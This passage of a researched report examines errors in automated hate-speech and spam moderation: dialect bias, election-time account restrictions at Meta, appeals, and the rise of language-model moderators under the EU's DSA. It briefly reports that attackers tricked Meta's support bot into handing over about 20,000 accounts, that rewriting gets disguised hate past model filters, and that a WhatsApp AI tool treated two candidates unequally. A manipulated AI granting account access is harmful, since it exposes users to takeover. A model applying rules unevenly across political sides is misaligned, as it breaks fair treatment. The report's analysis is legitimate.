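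*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured the trade-off with a list of offensive words. On English test sentences, the list flagged 53% of the harmless ones and missed 61% of the implied insults. Putting very common words back on the list lowered the share of insults missed to 46% but raised the share of harmless sentences flagged to 70%. The harmless sentences were chosen to resemble hate, so the list would flag a smaller share of ordinary posts.

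### African American English

False positives affect some groups more than others. Two 2019 studies found that classifiers were much more likely to flag tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both sentences as harmless.

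The researchers examined two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, trained a neural classifier on each collection, and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The table shows how often the classifiers applied a label that the workers had not:

| Training data and wrong label | African American English | English associated with white speakers |
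|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier's overall accuracy did not reveal this. It was 94.3% accurate on African American English and 87.5% on the other tweets, presumably because most tweets in the dialect were labeled "offensive" and the classifier used that label freely. It also made the opposite error more often for white-aligned English, labeling 7.9% of offensive or hateful tweets harmless, compared with 1.1% in African American English, so in effect it applied a lower threshold for flagging tweets in the dialect.

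The bias probably began with the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new workers to judge 1,351 tweets, and the workers said that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their judgements. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the text was the same in every condition, so the label depended partly on who the worker thought had written the tweet.

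Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-based classifiers on five collections of tweets, then ran them on tweets by two groups of users. The first group's language resembled that of mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the second group's resembled that of mostly white neighbourhoods. In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers gave a negative label significantly more often to the first group's tweets. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive and 4.9% hateful, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of the second group's.

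Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the study couldn't measure how many of the flags were wrong. Some of the gap could come from differences in how often the two groups used offensive words, so Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets containing the same word. Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with a common reclaimed spelling of a racial slur, one classifier labelled 58% of the first group's tweets hateful and 65% of the second group's. But among tweets containing "bitch", another classifier labelled 7.4% of the first group's tweets hateful and 2.7% of the second group's.

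The researchers suspected that the problem came partly from how training data is collected. Because hate speech is so rare, people building a collection often search for tweets containing offensive words, which can bring in many harmless tweets from communities that use those words casually. Labellers may then misjudge these tweets. For one of the five collections, 48% of the labellers were in Venezuela, and its creators did not consider whether that affected the labels.

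Developers can reduce classifiers' bias against African American English. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic text while reducing its reliance on features of the dialect. They report far fewer false positives on African American English and little loss of accuracy.

### The names of groups

A classifier can also learn to treat a group's name as evidence of hate. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Dixon and colleagues in which Perspective gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" had appeared mostly as an insult in its training comments. This is the reverse of padding, where adding an innocent word lowers a hateful post's score.

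*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) retested the machine-written texts that Shen and colleagues had collected and found that the fault remained. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that said gay people are awesome and that the writer was glad to be gay.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including ones from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. They flagged too many posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, and too many posts that countered hate speech. They also all missed implied hate, especially against LGBTQ people.

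### Current language models

The best recent test suggests that the names of groups now cause few false positives in leading language models. Wang and Song gave their four models hateful sentences and 96 harmless sentence templates, each completed with the names of seven groups in turn. On these templates, where only the group's name changed, the models' false-positive rates hardly differed between groups. The rates differed more on HateCheck as a whole, because it includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and the models often flagged those slurs.

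*Policy Over Purpose* studies reclaimed slurs using 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. The study measured how well eight language models and Perspective agreed with the majority judgement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and were worst for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers, where nearly every system did no better than chance.

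These models, which include GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, are well behind current ones. The researchers also counted any flag from some of the moderation models as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although they had not asked those models to decide that.

Some of the low agreement may come from the labels. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, who created the collection, found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) that members of the same community often disagreed about a post. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. There were only 21 labellers, recruited through groups for people who work in AI, so other members of these communities may see the posts differently.

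The researchers also asked each labeller whether they would report the post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for an author outside the group. A classifier given only the text can't determine whether the author belongs to the group.

Changing a model's policy to allow reclaimed slurs can also make it more lenient towards derogatory ones. When *Policy Over Purpose* added a sentence to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed language is allowed, the model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its average violation score fell by 0.13 for posts with reclaimed slurs and by 0.06 for posts with derogatory ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from greater leniency, as if the operator had raised the threshold, and the model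 would also miss more real abuse.

### When a filter can't tell the difference

Moving a threshold is useful only if hateful posts usually score higher than harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested this in 11 languages, using implied insults and harmless sentences that resemble hate. They measured how often a system scored a randomly chosen insult higher than a randomly chosen harmless sentence. A system that guessed would do so 50% of the time.

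The table shows results for two open moderation models, Qwen3Guard (the version with 8 billion weights) and PolyGuard:

| Model and language | Insult scored higher | Harmless sentences flagged | Implied insults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, English | 84% | 26% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard, Arabic | 59% | 29% | 63% |
| Qwen3Guard, Hindi in Latin letters | 54% | 20% | 77% |
| PolyGuard, English | 87% | 61% | 1% |
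| PolyGuard, Arabic | 59% | 69% | 16% |
| PolyGuard, Hindi in Latin letters | 54% | 57% | 40% |

In Arabic, PolyGuard caught many more insults than Qwen3Guard but flagged more than twice as many harmless sentences. Neither model was much better than guessing at telling insults from harmless sentences, and no threshold would make either reliable. Larger models did much better than a small version of Qwen3Guard in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic or Hindi.

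A filter can also have a low false-positive rate because it flags very little. The list of offensive words flagged only 4% of the harmless Arabic sentences, but it also missed every Arabic insult. Its false-positive rate alone would have suggested that it treated Arabic speakers especially well.

Two of the three authors work for a company that makes safety software, but they did not test its products. The models were built to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, so they might do better at their intended task.

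### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

Meta has had similar problems in practice. In September 2022, BSR, the consultancy that had reviewed Facebook's record in Myanmar, published a review of how Meta handled posts during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. Meta commissioned both reviews.

BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and their ability to share what was happening to them. Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. Its systems also proactively detected potentially violating posts at much higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it also left up more Hebrew posts that broke its rules.

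The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect than for more common ones. BSR thought the classifier had also learned from the mistakes of reviewers who did not know the dialect or culture well. Wrongly removed posts counted as violations against their authors, which could reduce the reach of their later posts.

At least one of the errors came from a person rather than a classifier. A worker at an outsourcing company added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list, taking the name from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, where some of the clashes were taking place.

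BSR found unintentional bias at Meta, but no evidence that Meta intended to discriminate. BSR did not publish the underlying error rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the bias was. Meta responded by building a Hebrew classifier.

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta had been hiding comments when its software was at least 80% certain that they were hostile. After Hamas attacked Israel that month and hostile comments surged, Meta lowered the threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

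Under the formula from Androutsopoulos and colleagues, an 80% threshold implies that hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as missing a hostile one. Lowering the threshold to 25% implies that missing a hostile comment is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one. If the software's estimates were accurate, three out of four comments scored right at the new 25% threshold were harmless. Given what BSR had said about the Arabic classifier, the estimates may not have been accurate.

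### Three election disputes in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Meta restricted accounts belonging to a president's campaign, a protest movement and a candidate for the US Senate, all close to elections. Each time, the company blamed errors in its systems, according to Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026). No published evidence links any of the three cases to a hate-speech classifier.

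The longest dispute was in Brazil, where President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was running against Flávio Bolsonaro, the son of a former president. In late September, Meta briefly stopped Lula's campaign page from running political advertisements. Martins (2026), in *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions*, reported that Meta said some of the page's activities broke its rules but did not specify which activities or which rules. On the same day, Meta took down an Instagram profile that had just published a popular video about scandals allegedly linked to Bolsonaro. It later reversed both decisions.

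Other complaints followed, involving several different systems:

- Posts by government ministers and activists disappeared. Meta attributed this to the electoral court's ban on AI-generated images, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Meta diz que veto do TSE a imagem de IA derrubou posts* (2026).
- WhatsApp's AI tool refused to make images of Lula but made campaign images for Bolsonaro. Meta admitted a fault, Pipoca Moderna's *IA da Meta censura criações centradas em Lula* (2026) reports.
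- Meta's translation software turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president", according to Lula's campaign.
- Meta acknowledged that it had wrongly blocked advertisements and miscounted views, according to Band's *Meta admite falhas e remove perfis irregulares após ação de Lula*.

Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October. Five days later, the court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. It found Meta's first response insufficient, and on 19 October it gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

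Meta denied favouring either side. It said that it had fixed the faults and that some had also affected Bolsonaro (Gomes, 2026, *Meta admite falhas na campanha de Lula, mas nega interferência nas eleições*). Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied, and that technical faults did not explain how the errors differed between the candidates. Federal prosecutors also sued Meta on 21 October.

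Lula won the runoff four days later with 51.8% of the valid votes. By early November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta. The admitted faults are good evidence that Meta's systems disrupted a campaign, but the public record does not show how often the faults affected each side or whether anyone intended the disruption.

On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, first blamed a surge in posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he said the surge had mainly been in reading. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts at about four times the earlier volume, and Meta's network security system mistook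 this activity for a bot's.

Ten days later, a week before the election, Instagram suspended an account that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time. Carbonaro (2026) reported in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that Instagram cited its rules on "account integrity" in its notice and that the account was back early the next morning. Meta again blamed its automation, but it is not publicly known which part of the system failed.

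Watching for bursts of activity works well against spam, but the No Kings case shows that it can also catch lawful speech, because a protest or a campaign in its final week produces bursts too. The filter is then most likely to block an account by mistake on the day when doing so causes the most damage, and restoring the account the next morning can't bring back the audience it lost.

### Wrongful account bans

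When a platform wrongly deletes an account, it also removes everything the owner has posted there. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her she could not appeal again. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises her case and others from an investigation by The New York Times.

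Another user, Athenia Rodney, had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years when hackers took over her accounts and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but Meta did not restore the accounts until the newspaper intervened.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Those five cases are therefore poor evidence against the new tools. Meta has not said how many mistakes its staff made, so readers cannot use the 13% figure to work out how many people it wrongly bans.

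Small error rates can add up for one person when a platform counts violations against an account. If someone posts ten times a day, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag three or four of their 3,650 posts a year. If the rate were five times as high for that person's dialect, roughly the gap Sap and colleagues found for "offensive" tweets, the classifier would wrongly flag about 18. On a platform that suspends people after a handful of violations, that difference might mean losing the account instead of getting a warning.

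### Political email

Spam filters also block lawful political speech, which has led to a long dispute about bias in the United States. The dispute began with *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020*, a 2022 study by Iqbal, Khan and colleagues at North Carolina State University. They created 102 email accounts and signed up for messages from 236 candidates for president and Congress. The accounts received more than 318,000 emails over five months.

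Gmail sent about two-thirds of the Republican candidates' emails to spam but less than a tenth of the Democrats', a gap of 59 percentage points. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of the Democrats' emails to spam, by about 20 and 14 points respectively.

These figures come from new accounts that had given the filters no feedback. When the researchers imitated a user who moved emails out of the spam folder, Gmail's gap shrank considerably. The researchers saw no reason to think any of the companies had created the differences deliberately.

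Nobody had independently decided which emails should be blocked, as was also true of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues compared. A gap could mean that Gmail was biased, or that one party's campaigns sent more mail that recipients reported as spam. Bias in Gmail would not explain why the other two services leaned the opposite way, but differences in how recipients or filters responded might.

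Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission that Gmail's filtering was an illegal contribution to Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023 after finding that Google had commercial reasons for filtering spam.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail sent nearly all RNC emails to spam for a few days at the end of each month, when fundraising matters most. Google replied that it does not filter email by political affiliation. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in August 2023, ruling that the RNC had not plausibly shown bad faith and that US law protects services that filter material they consider objectionable. The judge dismissed the RNC's amended complaint in July 2024.

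The dispute then moved to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. In August 2025, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Google's parent company about news reports that Gmail was blocking Republican fundraising emails while delivering similar ones from Democrats. Ferguson warned that partisan filtering might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices, but he did not find that Google had done anything wrong. Google replied that its filters use objective signals, such as how often people mark a sender's emails as spam, and apply them to all senders regardless of ideology.

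Equal rules can still produce unequal results if one party's senders attract more complaints. Google's August 2026 exemption for political committees also depends on complaints. Its limit is 0.3%, or three reports per 1,000 emails, so a fairly small group of opponents could try to push a committee over it by signing up for its emails and reporting them as spam.

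## Human review, appeals and outside checks

Athenia Rodney got her accounts back only after a newspaper took up her case. Platforms more routinely find a filter's mistakes by sending posts it classifies with low confidence to human reviewers, letting users appeal, and sometimes letting outsiders inspect a sample of decisions. These methods all work best when somebody has a reason to notice the mistake, which is often not the case when a filter misses a hateful post.

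### Posts that nobody checks

Suppose a platform deletes posts that score above 0.9, sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to reviewers, and leaves the rest up. Reviewers then spend their time on the posts that are hardest for the classifier. This system relies on low-scoring posts probably being harmless, and evasion attacks are designed to give harmful posts low scores. Adding a single positive sentence to a toxic phrase, as Berezin and colleagues did, could lower its score from above 0.9 to below 0.5, so the platform would leave it up without any reviewer seeing it.

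Coded language can have the same effect. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust and used a juice-box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". It warns that codes, jokes and disclaimers can make such posts look harmless to a system that lacks the context.

Reviewers could estimate roughly how much the filter misses by checking a very large random sample of low-scoring posts, but hateful posts are so rare among them that nearly all the missed ones would stay up. In the earlier example of a million posts, the middle threshold left 989,110 posts unflagged, of which 100 were hateful, so a reviewer reading unflagged posts at random would find a hateful one about once in every 9,900.

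User reports work badly when a post's readers agree with it. Nobody reported the Christchurch broadcast while it was live. The person or software handling a report can also make the wrong decision, as Meta did with several antisemitic posts during the Australian royal commission.

Appeals mostly correct wrongful removals. A user whose post disappears usually notices and wants it back. When a hateful post stays up, its author has no reason to complain, and the person it insults may never see it or may give up after the platform rejects a report. Demotion is harder to notice than removal, because a user can't easily tell whether a filter limited a post's reach or readers weren't interested.

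### Reviewers' mistakes and working conditions

Human reviewers also make many mistakes. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions will also learn their mistakes, which BSR suspected had happened with Palestinian Arabic. The Oversight Board (2024), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, warned that automation amplifies human error and said that machines already made most moderation decisions.

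Moderation work can also make people ill. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a report on language models and civil rights, calls human moderators vital for understanding context but says that human review is costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In 2024, lawyers in Kenya filed medical reports diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for the outsourcing company Sama. Those people were suing, so the reports don't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

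Many reviewers are also badly paid. According to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta outsourced moderation to Kenya partly to cut costs. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, a network of digital-rights groups, makes a similar complaint about the whole industry and adds that appeals are often slow or inadequate in poorer markets.

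All this is a strong reason to let software deal with videos of killings, but a weaker reason to automate decisions about sarcastic comments, which probably harm reviewers less and depend much more on context.

### Meta gives half its reviews to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on outside companies for review. It said people would still play a key part in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta also said the new systems could work in the languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages.

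In early results, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta's other examples were fake celebrity accounts, a hijacked account and a fake online shop. None of them involved hateful content, which often gives software less evidence than the link in a scam or the suspicious login pattern of a hijacked account.

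The change came faster than "the next few years" might suggest. That spring, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC says the cuts included people on the integrity teams, which deal with abuse of the platforms. The Financial Times, as cited by Wallace, reported that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and that Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year.

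Other reports made Meta's goal sound broader. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, described it as a share of staff, but the goal applied only to review requests in some categories. It isn't clear whether those categories include hateful content.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives more details from the Financial Times report. The newspaper expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputed that cost was the motive. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that such a fast rollout needed more oversight. Meta had been using Google's Gemini but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers.

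Meta's March announcement also covered an AI support assistant that can reset passwords and help users understand removals and appeals. By June, hackers had tricked Meta's support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, Hutchinson reports. Software that handles complaints therefore needs protection from attackers as much as the filter does.

In November, The Guardian published interviews with Meta employees. According to a summary by the news site bdnews24, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), they described "skeleton teams" after layoffs that had cut some groups by half or two-thirds. They also said the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Harrison Dupré quotes an employee who said that even people who knew somebody at Meta found it very difficult to reach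 anyone who could help. Another employee tried to contact certain teams and found they no longer existed.

In its reply, Meta cited the test averages mentioned earlier (13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and 10% more violations found) and said users could appeal.

The staff accounts and the test results can both be true. Employees hear about some of the failures, but nobody contacts them about a post that a model judged correctly. The accounts are good evidence that some mistakes have become harder to fix, but they can't show whether there are more mistakes overall.

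Repro Uncensored counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24's summary. That is about six times as many per month. But the count depends on which cases the group hears about, and the rise may partly reflect more people knowing to contact it.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Suppose that human reviewers in a test correctly remove 800 posts and wrongly remove 200. If Meta's "mistakes" are wrongful removals, the models would correctly remove 880 and wrongly remove 174. Moving a threshold wouldn't normally improve both figures, so the models would have been better than the reviewers at distinguishing violations from acceptable posts in that test.

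Whether the models judge hateful content better than human reviewers do depends partly on which posts Meta tested. Suppose nine-tenths of the reviewers' mistakes involved scams and the rest involved hateful content. If the models made 20% fewer mistakes on scams but 50% more on hateful content, they would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall. An average over many languages could likewise hide poor results in one of them, such as those Sabadin and colleagues found in Arabic.

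The sample also needs to match how Meta uses the models. If the models have the same error rate as in the test but make twice as many decisions as the reviewers did, they will make 74% more mistakes than the reviewers did.

Meta's results may also depend on who decided the right answers. If Meta compared the models with decisions by ordinary reviewers, the results would partly measure how well the models had learned to imitate those reviewers. A panel of experts would be a better standard, but experts also disagree about hateful content. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes is wrong 8.7% of the time, and a gap that small could depend on who was on the panel.

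Meta would also need to test the models against people trying to fool them. Users will adapt to the new system, and past posts only show how they tried to get around the old one. In the experiment by Jian and colleagues, repeated rewriting roughly doubled the share of disguised messages that got past language models.

A model that misses a particular wording will probably miss it again, so hateful users can share the wording and reuse it. When one human reviewer misses an insult, another may catch it the next time somebody posts it. A system that makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers could therefore still be easier to exploit. A useful test would let attackers adapt to the model over several rounds and have people check that the messages were still understandable.

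The Oversight Board's four co-chairs asked Meta for some of this information within days of the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages, but warned that AI systems still handled sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and to show how the models performed in different cultures and conflict zones.

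### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users more information than they get in most places. A platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must tell the user which law or rule it applied and what facts it relied on. It must also say whether it used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision.

The law makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which covers much of what people call spam. The exception keeps spammers from getting a detailed explanation of every failed message. People who post hate still get an explanation, as do users whose lawful posts a filter removes by mistake.

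Users have at least six months to appeal to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also appeal if the platform left it up, which lets them challenge false negatives. Platforms can't decide these appeals by software alone, and qualified staff have to supervise the process.

A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to an independent body for little or no fee. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by outside researchers and published by the European Commission in November 2026, concludes that this system is working but still developing. It identifies problems with deciding which disputes qualify, sharing case information, telling users the option exists, charging fees and carrying out decisions.

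Platforms must also publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The largest platforms must do this twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. They also send the reasons for individual decisions to a public database, which the Commission updates almost in real time.

These reports should make it possible to compare platforms, but their data is still too inconsistent. A standard format came into force in July 2025, but platforms and regulators were still discussing data quality, violation labels and inconsistencies in how companies report at a meeting on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

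The Commission has also pressed Meta to make its procedures easier to use. In October 2025, it raised concerns about how Facebook and Instagram let users report illegal content and challenge decisions. Meta offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) writes that the agreement spared Meta a possible fine but left other problems unsolved, including unjustified account bans.

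### Why reversal rates are hard to compare

A low rate of successful appeals may mean that a filter rarely makes mistakes, or that few people appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. Five per cent of the users whose posts it wrongly removed appeal, as do 1% of the others, which makes 5,000 justified appeals and 9,000 unjustified ones. The platform grants 4,000 of the justified appeals and rejects all the rest. It could then publish any of these figures:

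| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removals that were wrong | 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 10% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 4,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 4,000 ÷ 14,000 | 29% |

The platform would have to recheck a random sample of removals to calculate the first figure, because most people with a good case never appeal. If the platform made the appeal form harder to find and half as many people used it, the second figure would fall to about 0.2% even though the filter hadn't improved.

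Independent bodies see an even smaller selection of cases. The largest recent set of results comes from Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies that settle disputes under the DSA. The Centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report.

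The 74% is not an error rate for all platform decisions, because people are more likely to pursue a dispute when they have a good case, and 43,000 disputes are a tiny share of the decisions that large platforms make in a year. It also combines opposite errors, since the Centre's cases include satire that automated systems removed and homophobic abuse that stayed up. Nor does it measure hate-speech moderation alone, because fraud and scams produced more eligible disputes than any other policy area from April to September 2026.

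The rise from 59% is also hard to interpret because the mix of disputes may have changed, and the Centre introduced an option for users to let a platform reverse its decision when the Centre first contacts it. Still, the results show that many users with a good case did not get the right decision from the platform. According to *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026), the Centre had reported in May more than 1,700 cases in which it considered the platform's decision wrong, with recurring problems in hate speech and account bans.

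Appeals Centre Europe often can't review a dispute because the post is no longer public and the platform doesn't supply a copy. It asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content during the year and received two. The missing cases could distort the Centre's results in either direction. A decision in a user's favour isn't binding, and the Centre says it is unclear how often platforms carry out such decisions.

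### Independent researchers and the Oversight Board

Each appeal covers a single decision, so appeals can't show how a whole system performs. The DSA therefore also requires the largest platforms to publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, along with outside audits. An auditor could in principle recheck a random sample of decisions in each language and test the filter with disguised messages. But the published documents are so long and legalistic that Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe building an AI tool to help people search them.

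The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026*, published on 22 October 2026, assessed platforms including Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok before the midterm elections. It found that they had disclosed little about how their AI features worked, how they tested those features or how far the features had replaced human oversight. The platforms gave outside researchers in the United States little or no access, and any access they gave was voluntary, whereas the DSA gives vetted researchers a legal right to data.

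The Institute also found that platforms were cutting back their own safety teams and fact-checking by outside organisations, and relying more on automated systems and crowdsourcing. It acknowledged that these methods can handle more content, but called relying mainly on them during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition". The report is about disclosure and does not measure error rates, so it can't show that automated moderation was worse. Meta's disputed restrictions in Brazil and the United States that autumn show why outsiders wanted more information.

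The Oversight Board, which began evaluating language models in 2026, may be able to learn more. Its first study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The study tested how models answer users' questions, so it doesn't show which posts they would remove. It is still a reason to check whether a language-model moderator treats criticism of some governments differently.

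A second project deals with moderation directly. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced on 1 October that the Board would write guidance for the whole industry, drawing partly on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. Most outsiders have less access, but confidentiality may limit what the Board can publish. The Board also depends on Meta for funding, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out.

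The Board asked the public how platforms should decide which cases to send to human reviewers, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit language-model moderators. By then, language models had been handling about half of Meta's review requests for at least three months.
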